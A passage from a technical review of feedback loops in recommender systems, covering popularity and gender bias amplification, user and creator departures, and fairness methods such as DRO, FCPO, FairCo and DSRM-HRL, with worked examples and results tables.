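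When a system trained only once, similar users first became slightly more alike than they were under the ideal recommender, but the difference then disappeared. When a system retrained after every round on all choices so far, users kept becoming more alike without liking their choices correspondingly more. The users who did worst compared with the ideal recommender had generally become most similar to their nearest neighbour. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the data during repeated retraining could make users less alike and give them items they liked more. To limit the feedback loop this way, engineers have to keep applying the weights as new data arrive.

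*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) simulated a feedback loop using about a million real film ratings by 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. In each of 20 rounds, simulated users added recommended films to their records and the system retrained. With all three recommendation methods, the system came to recommend fewer different films, and the average popularity of the recommended films rose.

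The arithmetic behind this is simple. If the recommended films are more popular than the films in the data by an average of $\theta$ ratings, then adding $K$ new ratings to $D$ old ones raises the average popularity in the data by

$$\frac{K\theta}{D+K}$$

For example, adding 50,000 ratings to a million, with $\theta=200$, raises the average by about 9.5. The next model trains on this more popular mix, and the average keeps rising as long as $\theta$ is positive.

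Women made up 28% of the users and gave 25% of the ratings. Their recorded tastes moved further from the starting point than men's did, and closer to the tastes of the original population, whose ratings came mostly from men. Mansoury and colleagues point out that only the system's record of people's tastes changed. A recommender trained on that record would still serve women less well.

The simulation probably overstates the effect. The probability that a user accepted a film depended only on its position in the list, so users could not reject popular films that they disliked. Such rejections might have corrected the system.

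Differences between countries can grow in the same way. *Oh, Behave!* (Lesota, Geiger and Walder, 2024) simulated music listening and found that most of the recommendation models it tested reduced the share of music by artists from the listener's own country. In the long term, this reduction most affected listeners from less represented countries, such as Finland.

### Artist gender over repeated rounds

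A reinforcing loop can also make a correction easier to maintain. For *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) interviewed nine musicians, seven of them men. All nine thought it important to promote music by women, and some favoured a gradual change so that listeners would not be put off. The team then examined a standard recommendation algorithm on data from the music service Last.fm.

The algorithm gave women 25.4% of the places in its lists of ten artists, almost exactly their 25.3% share of users' past listening. However, it ranked women lower than men. On average, the first woman appeared 6.8 places below the top, compared with 0.6 places for the first man.

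The team simulated 20 rounds in which users listened to all ten recommended artists and the system then retrained. To give women more exposure, the team moved every man down the ranking by a fixed number of places. Moving men down seven places raised women's share of recommendations almost two percentage points above their share of past listening and reduced ranking accuracy by an average of 4.9%. Moving men down 20 places raised women's share more than six points above their share of past listening but reduced accuracy by 15.0%. In later rounds, the rule had to move fewer artists because the retrained algorithm was already recommending more women.

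Because real users don't listen to everything a system recommends, Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024), in *It's Not You, It's Me*, simulated four kinds of user over five rounds. Some listened to everything, some skipped artists at random, some often stopped partway down the list, and some often stopped partway and were also 10% more likely to choose male artists. Female artists' exposure depended much more on the re-ranking rule than on the kind of user, and it changed little from round to round. However, a 10% preference is mild, so the test does not rule out a larger effect from strongly biased listeners.

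Among the re-ranking rules, moving only the highest-ranked woman to the top of the list balanced exposure better than FA\*IR, a more complex method that prevents statistically significant under-representation. Moving every man down seven places was again the most effective rule.

*Modeling Bias Evolution in Fashion Recommender Systems* (Goodarzi and Canbaz, 2025) also found that biases in the system's data and design had a larger effect than users' own biases. This is weak evidence, because the finding comes from a model that has not yet been fitted to real shopping data and that assumes any attempt to reduce bias improves the recommendations.

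A 2020 field study on Spotify by Epps-Darling and colleagues, cited by Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, supports the idea that recommendations can shift listening habits. When Spotify recommended more tracks by women, users went on to choose more music by women when picking songs for themselves.

### A balancing loop at YouTube Music

In live tests at YouTube Music, a feedback loop worked against an attempt to help new items. The app's homepage ranks songs, albums, artists and playlists with a model that trains continuously on the past four weeks of behaviour. People often replay familiar songs, so the model learns to favour those songs, and new releases get fewer chances to build a listening history. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to counter this, each in a test with millions of daily visitors.

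The simplest method was to multiply the scores of new releases by a bonus. These releases appeared on users' screens far more often in the first days, but the number of appearances returned to normal within a few more days. Over the two-week test, engagement with new releases did not change significantly, and overall homepage engagement fell by 0.28%.

Ranganathan and colleagues explain that users ignored many of the extra recommendations. The homepage's rules demote items people see but don't click, and the ranking model also learned from the ignored recommendations when it was next trained. The test does not show how much the rules and the retraining each contributed, although the team says the rules react faster.

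This loop can be useful because it stops the service from repeatedly recommending songs people don't want. But it doesn't distinguish between a song that listeners have rejected and one that hasn't yet reached the right listeners. A musician whose song got a few days of extra exposure to the wrong listeners could end up no better off.

Correcting for position bias helped some neglected music but not new releases. Ranganathan and colleagues trained the model to separate the effect of an item's position on the page from the item's appeal, then ignored position when ranking. Engagement with music that was new to the listener rose by 4.7%, and the least-shown 20% of items appeared 9.2% more often. Engagement with releases from the past week fell by 3.4%. They suggest that new releases by popular artists had benefited from position bias. The correction also provided no evidence about songs that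 hardly anyone had heard.

A UCB-style bonus for items with uncertain predictions did better for new releases. Engagement rose by 3.3% for releases from the past week and by 7.8% for those from the past day, although the variety of artists fell by about 1%.

These tests compare possible remedies with the existing homepage, so they do not measure how much the feedback loop narrows what people hear. To measure that, YouTube would need a comparison group whose recommendations came from a model not trained on responses to its own earlier recommendations. Two weeks is also too short to show whether listeners' habits, or the careers of the musicians they discover, would change.

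## Users and creators who leave

A recommender can learn only from the people who still use it. If one group gets worse recommendations and more of its members leave, the next round of training data contains less about that group, even if every record is accurate. In the simulated sampling loop, one group fell from 504 users to 89, but the groups differed sharply in interest from the start. A group can shrink in the same way even when all groups start out equal in size and equally well served.

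### How an even audience becomes lopsided

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the process with a loss, a number that rises as the system serves a user worse. Let $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ be the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, $R_k^{(t)}$ the group's average loss in that round, and $b_k$ the number of newcomers per round. Then

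$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k^{(t)}\big)+b_k$$

where $\nu$ gives the group's retention, the share of its users who stay for the next round. Retention falls as loss rises. In every round, the system retrains on its current users and minimises their average loss.

Suppose a feed mixes music and news in the same proportion for everyone. A user's loss is the squared distance between the feed's share of music and the share they want, which is 1 for music fans and 0 for news fans. Retention, the fraction of a group that stays each round, is 1 minus the loss. The average loss is lowest when the share of music in the feed equals the share of music fans in the audience. Each group gains 100 newcomers per round. With 400 users in each group, the lowest-loss feed is half music, a quarter of each group leaves, and the newcomers replace them exactly. The table shows what happens if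 chance makes the groups slightly unequal.

| Round | Music fans | News fans | Music in the feed | Retention, music fans | Retention, news fans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 380 | 52.5% | 77% | 72% |
| 1 | 425 | 375 | 53.1% | 78% | 72% |
| 2 | 432 | 369 | 53.9% | 79% | 71% |
| 3 | 440 | 362 | 54.9% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | 598 | 250 | 70.5% | 91% | 50% |

At first, the gap between the groups grows by about a quarter per round. Meanwhile, the average loss over all users falls from 0.249 to 0.208, because users who like music make up a growing share of those who remain. An engineer who watched only the average would think the service was improving.

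Hashimoto and colleagues derive a condition for this to happen. If $K$ groups start with equal sizes and the same loss $R$, the balance is unstable when

$$\rho>\frac{K\,(1-\nu(R))}{-\nu'(R)}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how strongly a small change in the mix of users shifts loss from one group to another. The right-hand side is large when many users leave and newcomers replace them, or when retention hardly depends on loss. In the feed example, $\rho=1$ and the right-hand side is 0.5, so the balance is unstable. If retention were still 75% at the balance but less than half as sensitive to loss, the gap would shrink. If the feed could show each group its own mix of content, $\rho$ would be zero.

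Rewarding an RL policy for retention would not solve the problem. In this example, the mix that keeps the most users for the next round also minimises average loss. Optimising over more rounds makes the problem worse. If each group starts with 400 users, an all-music feed would lose every current news fan and cut the audience from 800 to 600. But no music fan would leave, so the audience would return to 800 by the third round and then keep growing, while an even mix would stay at 800. A policy trained to give future rounds enough weight would therefore serve only one of two equal groups. Endless growth is unrealistic, but even if retention were a tenth lower at every level of loss, the all-music feed would settle at 1,100 users, compared with about 615 for the even mix.

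### Training for the worst-served group

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which replaces the average loss with the highest average loss that any reweighting of the users could produce, within a set limit. Engineers choose $\alpha_{\min}$, the smallest group share they want to protect, and this sets the limit at a chi-squared divergence of $(1/\alpha_{\min}-1)^2$. DRO then gives an upper bound on the loss of every group at least that large, without needing to know who belongs to which group.

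In practice, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)^2\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\eta$ is a cutoff. With $\eta=0.4$, a loss of 0.3 counts for nothing, a loss of 0.5 counts as 0.01 and a loss of 1.0 counts as 0.36. In the feed example, minimising the worst group's loss gives an even mix, so groups of 420 and 380 become 415 and 385 in the next round.

The team first tested DRO on a simulated classification task with two groups of equal size. With ordinary training, the model was accurate for both groups at first, but in most runs, after about 300 rounds, one group shrank and the model's accuracy for it fell rapidly. With DRO, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

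The second test used autocomplete systems trained on tweets in Standard American English and African-American English. A thousand crowd workers each retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects, rated their satisfaction, and said whether they would keep using the system. For African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. A group that gains $b$ new users each round and retains a constant fraction $\nu$ would settle at $b/(1-\nu)$ users, so raising retention from 0.70 to 0.85 would double its size.

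However, the team inferred retention from the survey answers and simulated the later rounds, so nobody in this test left a service. The workers also retyped text in a dialect the team had assigned, which may not have been their own.

Another weakness of DRO for recommenders is that it gives the most weight to users whose behavior the model predicts badly, and these may include bots and people who click by accident as well as neglected minorities. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's data can look like data from a minority group.

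### Fairness rules that speed up departures

Another common remedy is a rule that equalises some statistic between groups. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) show in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that such a rule can create a feedback loop. They use the same retention model for two groups, with a system that accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold, as a job site might when deciding whether to recommend an opening. Without a fairness rule, the system gives each group the threshold that causes the fewest errors for that group, regardless of its size. A rule that links the two thresholds forces a compromise between them, which favours the larger group because the system minimises total errors.

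Suppose the best threshold is 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. Each group has a 10% error rate at its own best threshold, and the rate rises by one percentage point for every 0.01 the threshold moves away. Retention is 1 minus the error rate, and equal numbers join each group. With separate thresholds, both groups keep 90% of their users and end up the same size. If a rule requires one threshold for everyone and A starts slightly larger, total errors are lowest at 0.6. Group B then has a 30% error rate. With $\beta$ for newcomers and $\pi$ for retention, the sizes settle at the ratio

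$$\frac{N_A}{N_B}=\frac{\beta_A}{\beta_B}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_B}{1-\pi_A}=\frac{0.3}{0.1}=3$$

so B ends up with a quarter of the users instead of half.

Zhang and colleagues prove that once a group's share starts to fall in their model, it keeps falling under any of three rules: a common threshold, equal acceptance rates, or equal false positive rates. In their simulations, one group could end up as a small minority even when more of its members joined each round. Equalising overall error rates kept the groups in proportion to their numbers of newcomers, because errors drove people away. If people left because the system rejected them, that rule could fail too. A platform needs to know why its users leave to choose a rule.

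Keeping the groups in proportion is also a limited goal. If the lowest achievable error rate is 10% for one group and 30% for the other, a system can equalise the rates only by raising the first group's to 30%. The first group would then shrink from 10 times the number of users who join it each round to 3.3 times that number, and the second group would gain nothing.

### Creators who need a minimum audience

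*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) reviews models of creators, which usually assume that a creator leaves when their exposure or engagement over a certain period falls below a threshold. In the six-user example from Mladenov and colleagues, giving every user their best match drives away a creator and lowers total reward.

To avoid this, the team chooses the matches and the surviving creators together. Let $\pi_{q,c}$ be the share of requests of type $q$ that go to creator $c$, $\bar Q(q)$ the expected number of such requests, and $m_c$ the audience that $c$ needs. With $f$ turning user $u$'s sequence of rewards $r^\pi(u)$ into a measure of benefit, the problem is

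$$\max_\pi\sum_u\mathbb{E}\big[f(r^{\pi}(u))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_q\bar Q(q)\,\pi_{q,c}\ge m_c\ \text{ for every creator } c \text{ the system recommends}$$

Each creator therefore gets either a large enough audience or none. Finding the best set of creators is computationally hard, so the team first solved an easier version in which a creator could be partly included, then rounded the result.

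In simulations where some topics were much more popular than others, an average of 34.4 creators survived when each user got their best match, compared with 42.0 under the constrained matching. The constrained matching also raised average user welfare from −5.68 to −3.40, where the maximum was zero. When topics were equally popular, it raised the number of surviving creators only from 43.8 to 48.0.

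Some of the best-served users lost out. In another of the team's examples, keeping a creator raises total welfare by a small amount $\varepsilon$ but lowers one user's welfare by $8\varepsilon$. The method protects creators only when this benefits users overall, so it can drop a creator whose few fans gain less than others would lose. It assumes that the platform knows every creator's threshold and every user's tastes, and that neither changes. Mladenov and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic.

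Losses can be much larger if users leave as well. *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (2024) constructs a case in which giving users their best matches drives away a creator, then a user, then another creator, until only two of each remain. A method that plans ahead keeps everyone. With 100 users and 100 creators, the best-match method would eventually produce about 2% as much engagement as the method that plans ahead. The case is deliberately extreme, but the paper also proves that the best-match method can do badly on average when tastes are random.

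How a platform earns money may also affect which creators stay. In the model in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a platform funded by advertising excludes more low-ability creators than a policy designed for viewers would, and it is harder for subjects with small audiences to keep any creators.

### New items with no record

A new item is at a disadvantage even if its creator is patient. Matrix factorisation learns an item's numbers from the people who have interacted with it, so it has almost no information about an item that nobody has seen. In *Enhancing New-item Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems*, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2025) replayed data from the games platform Steam in five stages, adding new games at each one. By the fifth stage, the added games made up 51% of what users chose, but matrix factorisation hardly ever recommended them.

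Their method, FairAgent, starts from an existing recommender and uses Q-learning to build each user's list. It fills the pool of candidates with new and old items in the same proportion as in the user's history. The reward for each recommendation is

$$R=R_{\text{acc}}+\alpha R_{\text{fair}}+\beta R_{\text{new}}$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards items the user likes, and the reward is larger for items near the top of the list. $R_{\text{fair}}$ is positive when a recommendation brings the balance of exposure between new and old items closer to the balance in the user's history. $R_{\text{new}}$ is 1 for a new item the user likes and 0.1 for one they ignore. The table shows averages over the five stages for lists of 20 items, with matrix factorisation as the existing recommender. The hit rate measures accuracy.

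| Data | New items in lists, before | New items in lists, with FairAgent | Hit rate, before | Hit rate, with FairAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec, small | 0% | 30.0% | 60.4% | 96.0% |
| KuaiRec, large | 0% | 34.4% | 72.4% | 82.5% |
| Steam | 0% | 13.5% | 53.3% | 51.4% |

Three earlier fairness methods left the share of new items at zero in all three cases. On the Kuaishou data, FairAgent improved both fairness and accuracy because viewers wanted new videos. Steam users were more attached to older games, so improving fairness reduced accuracy. The Steam result in the table matches the result for a version without the reward $R_{\text{new}}$. Including that reward raised the share of new items to 17.3% but lowered the hit rate to 44.8%.

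These tests replayed old data, so they don't show whether creators would stay. A user's history is also a doubtful standard of fairness, because someone who has mostly seen old items will appear to prefer them. A new item may come from an established creator, so more exposure for new items doesn't necessarily help new creators.

The live test on Kwai gives better evidence that early viewers help a new video. Chen and colleagues tried to find only 200 viewers for each new video, but the first version of their system raised the number of new videos reaching 1,000 showings by 11.7% and the number reaching 10,000 by 8.4%. The ordinary recommender must have supplied most of those showings, presumably because it now had some viewer responses to learn from. The team also gave more weight to likes and comments than to watch time, because creators can't see how long people watch.

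Finding an audience for new work can drive users away. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) studies a system that must try different kinds of content to learn what a user likes, while each poor recommendation may make the user leave. The paper shows that the best policy stops exploring after a finite time.

### Evidence from real departures

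Most of these results about departures come from models. Hashimoto and colleagues used survey answers to simulate departures, Zhang and colleagues assumed a retention formula even when they used real income data, and Mladenov and colleagues assumed the creators' thresholds. Fairness benchmarks that end a simulated session after poor recommendations do not measure whether a real person would leave for good.

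One of the few live experiments took place on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job-matching service that recommends candidates to recruiters. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) found that users with very few recent matches were much more likely to stop using the service, while additional matches made little difference for users who already had several. This is only a correlation. Candidates with few matches may be less committed to looking for work, and some people leave a job site because they have found a job.

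The team then raised the ranking of candidates who had recently received fewer than three messages from recruiters and were reasonably likely to match. The boost was smaller for candidates who already appeared near the top of many lists. For four weeks in November and December 2025, about 3,000 recruiters saw the adjusted rankings and a similar number saw the usual ones. The odds that a candidate would stop using the service were 4.3% lower with the adjusted rankings, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.128). If 20% of candidates left under the usual rankings, odds 4.3% lower would mean that about 19.3% left.

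The experiment may understate the effect, because just over half of the candidates appeared to recruiters in both groups. Among those who appeared to only one group, the odds were 5.2% lower, but this difference was also not statistically significant. Ute and colleagues found no sign that more companies left, but they did not check whether the boosted candidates received more messages or matches.

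*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) reports that a ranking method designed for retention kept significantly more users than methods that maximised matches or fairness. The experiments used synthetic data and data from a large online dating platform, but did not include live users. The paper argues that fairness between users does not reliably keep them on a platform, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' warning about rules that equalise the wrong thing.

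Departures also make other outcomes harder to measure. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment on a social media platform in which users in the treatment and control groups left at different rates. The study counted the activity of people who left as zero instead of dropping them from the averages. A fairness test that surveyed only the remaining users could make a recommender look better because it had driven away the people it served worst.

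There is even less evidence about creators. The Kwai test counted how many creators posted each day, so its 2.9% increase could mean that fewer creators left or that the same creators posted more often.

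## Methods that correct the learning system

When cleaning the data does not make a recommender fair, engineers can change what it learns to do or adjust its rankings afterwards. Most of these methods are designed to give more exposure to less popular items or to particular groups of items. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) found relatively little work on treating users fairly over time.

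### A fairness term in the reward

The simplest method adds a second term to the reward:

$$\tilde r_t=r_t+\lambda f_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the ordinary reward, $f_t$ measures how fair the recommendation at step $t$ is, and $\lambda$ sets how much fairness counts. FairAgent, the method that gave new games and videos more exposure, works this way.

In the earlier example, 20% of users like film A and 19% like film B. A fixed bonus of 0.02 for showing film B raises its reward to 0.21, so the policy switches from showing everyone film A to showing everyone film B. The bonus can divide views between the films only if it depends on how much exposure each has already had. If film B earns the bonus only while its share of views is below 49%, the policy shows film B below that share and film A otherwise.

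A policy can learn to do this only if its state includes past exposure. Zhang and Wang describe a framework that meets this condition. Its state combines users' changing preferences with the current level of fairness, and its reward combines accuracy with fairness.

The weight $\lambda$ is also hard to set. If the share of users who liked film A rose to 23%, the bonus of 0.02 would be too small and film B would disappear again. Engineers therefore have to retune $\lambda$ whenever the ordinary reward changes.

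### A limit on long-run exposure

A constraint avoids this problem by limiting exposure directly. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation*, train a policy to solve

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma_c^{t}C_t\Big]\le\sum_t\gamma_c^{t}\,\alpha' K$$

where $C_t$ is the number of popular items in the list of $K$ items shown at step $t$, $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for these counts, and $\alpha'$ is the largest share of recommendations that popular items may take. With $\alpha'=0.4$, the policy may show two popular items for every three less popular ones. The team counts the most-shown 20% of items as popular, so equal exposure per item would require $\alpha'=0.2$.

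The FCPO method trains three neural networks. The first is the policy, the second predicts future reward, and the third predicts the future exposure of popular items. Each update changes the policy to raise predicted reward while keeping predicted exposure within a limit. The new policy must also stay close to the old one, because the predictions may be unreliable for a very different policy.

FCPO also updates the list of popular items as exposure changes. To show why, Ge and colleagues imagine two popular items, A and B, and two less popular ones, C and D. A rule requires every recommendation list to contain one item from each pair. If users click on D more than on C, the system keeps choosing D. The rule still holds, but D gets most of the exposure meant for both C and D. *Fairness of Exposure in Dynamic Recommendation* (2023) gives a similar example, in which each of five rounds meets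 a fairness target but individual items end up with unequal total exposure.

The team tested FCPO on two MovieLens datasets, one with 100,000 film ratings and the other with a million. The table shows results for lists of 20 films. Recall is the share of the films in a user's later history that appeared in the list. The last row shows results for a standard recommender with its lists re-ranked by a separate fairness method.

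| Method | Recall, small set | Popular films, small set | Gini, small set | Recall, large set | Popular films, large set | Gini, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCPO, limit 100% | 14.5% | 86% | 0.97 | 8.0% | 92% | 0.99 |
| FCPO, limit 80% | 10.4% | 66% | 0.95 | 6.4% | 71% | 0.97 |
| FCPO, limit 40% | 3.3% | 37% | 0.73 | 3.7% | 61% | 0.88 |
| Re-ranked matrix factorisation | 4.2% | 91% | 0.83 | 3.2% | 99% | 0.91 |

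A limit of 100% allows every recommendation to be popular, so the fairness constraint contributes almost nothing to FCPO's high recall in the first row. Tightening the limit to 40% cut recall by more than three quarters on the small set. On the large set, popular films still took 61% of the places despite the 40% limit, so a policy that satisfies a constraint in training can evidently violate it on new data.

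Limiting a group's exposure also does little to spread exposure evenly within each group. With the 80% limit, FCPO recommended fewer popular films than the re-ranked system, but its Gini coefficient was higher on both data sets, meaning that exposure was less evenly spread.

Discounting also lets a policy meet the exposure limit while showing mostly popular items over a long session. With $\gamma_c=0.9$ and a limit of 60%, a policy could show only less popular items for the first five steps and only popular ones afterwards. It would stay within the limit because the later steps carry about $0.9^5\approx59\%$ of the total weight. To prevent this, engineers could set $\gamma_c$ close to 1 or limit exposure separately in each period.

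In a longer test of 400 recommendations, FCPO kept exposure fairer than re-ranking did, although its results fluctuated more. The comparison gave FCPO an advantage because it could adjust after every recommendation, while the re-ranking method updated its groups only after every hundred.

### A controller that repays lost exposure

A third method corrects the ranking while the system runs, without changing the training. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) introduces FairCo, which raises items in the ranking in proportion to how much exposure their group has missed. It is based on a proportional controller, which works like a heater that runs harder the further a room is below its target temperature.

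FairCo first compares the exposure that two groups have received relative to their merit:

$$D_\tau(G_i,G_j)=\frac{\overline{\text{Exp}}_\tau(G_i)}{\text{Merit}(G_i)}-\frac{\overline{\text{Exp}}_\tau(G_j)}{\text{Merit}(G_j)}$$

Here $\overline{\text{Exp}}_\tau(G)$ is the average probability, over the first $\tau$ users, that a user looked at an item from group $G$. The group's merit is the average share of users who want its items, which the system estimates from clicks with inverse-propensity weights. For the next user, FairCo ranks each item $d$ in group $G$ by

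$$\hat R(d\mid x)+\lambda\,\text{err}_\tau(d),\qquad \text{err}_\tau(d)=(\tau-1)\max_{i}D_{\tau-1}(G_i,G)$$

where $\hat R(d\mid x)$ is the item's estimated relevance to a user with features $x$. The error is zero for the group that has had the most exposure relative to its merit. Morik and colleagues used $\lambda=0.01$ throughout.

One of their examples is a news site with ten right-leaning articles that 51% of readers want and ten left-leaning articles that the other 49% want. Ranking by relevance puts all the right-leaning articles on top. In their simulations, a reader looks at rank $k$ with probability $1/\log_2(k+1)$, which averages 0.454 over the top ten places and 0.250 over the next ten. A difference of two percentage points in relevance therefore gives the right-leaning articles 82% more exposure.

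Suppose FairCo starts after 100 readers have seen this ranking. The disparity is $0.454/0.51-0.250/0.49\approx0.38$, so the error for left-leaning articles is about 38 and their bonus is 0.38. This raises their score from 0.49 to 0.87, which puts them above the right-leaning articles at 0.51. Each reader who sees the new order reduces the error by about 0.44. After about 83 more readers, the error has fallen to 2 and the bonus to 0.02, which equals the original difference in relevance. The two groups then alternate at the top. From then on the disparity is about $2/\tau$, or 0.002 after 1,000 readers.

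Morik and colleagues prove that the disparity shrinks at this $1/\tau$ rate, however unfair the ranking was before. They assume that merit estimates are fixed and that ranking a neglected group higher always reduces the disparity.

Their experiments also show that estimating relevance accurately does little for fairness. In simulations with 30 news articles, ranking by unbiased relevance estimates gave readers the best results but was only slightly fairer than ranking by raw clicks. FairCo reduced unfairness substantially with a small loss in ranking quality. It did the same in a test with 100 films from five studios, where the team filled in missing ratings with predictions and simulated the users.

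FairCo can equalise clicks, rather than exposure, relative to merit. In the film test, this could make exposure less fair, so a platform has to decide whether it owes creators fair exposure or fair clicks.

### Entropy bonuses

Another way to spread exposure is to reward a policy for varying its recommendations. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_t+\kappa H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

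where $H$ is the entropy of the policy's choices in state $s_t$ and $\kappa$ is the weight of the bonus. DORL also uses entropy, but it measures how varied the old system's choices were, whereas this bonus depends on the new policy's own choices.

For a single decision, the best policy shows item $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\kappa}$. If ten items earn the same reward, the only best policy is now to show them equally often, so the choice between them is no longer arbitrary. In the two-film example, film A gets 52% of the views and film B gets 48% when $\kappa=0.1$, and the split is 73% to 27% when $\kappa=0.01$.

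The higher value of $\kappa$ is impractical for a large catalogue. Suppose the service also has 100 films that nobody likes. With $\kappa=0.1$, each gets about 14% as many views as film A, so together they take 88% of all views. With $\kappa=0.01$, they get almost none, but film B falls back to 27% of views. No single value of $\kappa$ can both protect a close competitor and keep out many poor items, unless the system removes the poor items first.

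### Cleaning the user's state

Lu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fairness Begins with State* that most fairness methods act too late. A recommender infers a user's tastes from clicks, which partly reflect what the user was shown in the past. Lu and colleagues claim that this distortion makes accuracy and fairness seem to conflict more than they do. If the state, which is the recommender's representation of the user, reflected what the user liked, the policy could find less popular items that suit them.

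Their first piece of evidence is weak. They found a correlation between how many users a video was shown to and its reward, with $R^2$ above 0.85. But they measured reward by how many users played the video, which rises with the number of users who see it. If half the users shown each video played it, the correlation would be perfect even though no video had an unfair advantage per showing.

In a second, more informative test, the team gave cleaned states to DNaIR, an existing fairness-aware recommender, without changing its policy method or reward. On the KuaiRec data, the exposure gap between popular and less popular videos shrank by 88%, and simulated sessions became 18.4% longer.

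The cleaning uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. Training adds random noise to a state in small steps. After $k$ steps the state is

$$s^{(k)}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,s^{(0)}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

where $s^{(0)}$ is the observed state, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_k$ falls towards zero as $k$ grows. The network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from the noisy state, the step number and the observed state. To clean a state, the system applies these predictions in reverse, removing a little noise at a time.

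Nothing in this training objective is specific to popularity. The training data contains no examples of users' true tastes, and the network learns to remove random noise, although the paper stresses that popularity bias is systematic. The network could predict the noise perfectly without cleaning anything, because it receives the observed state as an input. For example, if $\bar\alpha_k=0.64$, the observed value is 0.5 and the noisy value is 1.0, then $\epsilon=(1.0-0.8\times0.5)/0.6=1$. Reversing the process with perfect predictions would return the original, distorted state. Any useful cleaning must therefore come from errors in the network's predictions, which may smooth out some details.

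In the team's two-dimensional plot, the original states cluster by the popularity of what users watched, while the cleaned states cluster by subject. Between 10 and 30 diffusion steps of cleaning worked best. Using 500 steps cut the average session on KuaiRec to 14.7 recommendations, probably because it also erased users' individual tastes.

### Two policies for two time scales

Lu and colleagues combine the cleaned state with a hierarchical policy, in which one policy sets goals for another. The upper policy looks at the state and chooses two weights, $\omega_{\text{acc}}$ for accuracy and $\omega_{\text{fair}}$ for fairness. Its reward is the user's response plus a measure of how evenly the system spreads exposure, such as the negative of the Gini coefficient. The lower policy then scores each video $i$ by

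$$\omega_{\text{acc}}\,\text{Sim}(\hat s_t,e_i)-\omega_{\text{fair}}\log(\text{pop}_i)$$

where $\text{Sim}$ measures how well the video matches the cleaned state $\hat s_t$, $e_i$ is the video's list of numbers, and $\text{pop}_i$ is its popularity.

Suppose one video has a popularity of 1,000 and a match of 0.8, and another has a popularity of 10 and a match of 0.7. With $\omega_{\text{acc}}=1$ and $\omega_{\text{fair}}=0.01$, the popular video scores higher, at 0.73 to 0.68. With $\omega_{\text{fair}}=0.03$, the less popular video scores higher, at 0.63 to 0.59. The paper calls the fairness goal a constraint, but this formula trades fairness off against accuracy, so a popular video can still score higher if it matches well enough.

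The team compared the full method, DSRM-HRL, with seven others in KuaiSim, a simulator built on the KuaiRec and KuaiRand data. The table shows averages over three training runs, with sessions of at most 30 recommendations. The exposure gap is the absolute difference between the proportions of popular and less popular videos in the recommendations.

| Method | Designed for fairness? | KuaiRec: session length | KuaiRec: exposure gap | KuaiRand: session length | KuaiRand: exposure gap |
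|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | No | 13.4 | 0.498 | 13.7 | 0.923 |
| TD3 | No | 15.6 | 0.428 | 16.2 | 0.344 |
| BCQ | No | 20.8 | 0.021 | 17.1 | 0.295 |
| MOFIR | Yes | 13.7 | 0.668 | 13.9 | 0.813 |
| DORL | Yes | 14.7 | 0.466 | 13.7 | 0.946 |
| DNaIR | Yes | 21.7 | 0.083 | 16.3 | 0.559 |
| SAC4IR | Yes | 22.0 | 0.013 | 14.0 | 0.674 |
| DSRM-HRL | Yes | 26.6 | 0.008 | 24.1 | 0.011 |

DSRM-HRL had the longest sessions and the smallest gap on both data sets. Its total reward per session was 31% higher than the next best method's on KuaiRec and 53% higher on KuaiRand.

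The earlier fairness methods did surprisingly badly. MOFIR had a larger gap than A2C, an ordinary RL method, on KuaiRec, and DORL was about as unequal as A2C on both data sets. BCQ, which has no fairness term and keeps its policy close to the choices in its training data, had a smaller gap on KuaiRand than all four earlier fairness methods. When the team raised the session limit on KuaiRec to 50 recommendations, BCQ's gap (0.037) was slightly smaller than DSRM-HRL's (0.044). The same change raised DNaIR's gap from 0.083 to 0.660, so a method's ranking can depend heavily on the test.

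Videos can get unequal exposure even when the gap is small. If the two proportions are shares of the recommendations, a gap of zero means that the most popular 20% of videos get half the recommendations and the other 80% get the rest. A popular video would then get four times as much exposure on average as a less popular one.

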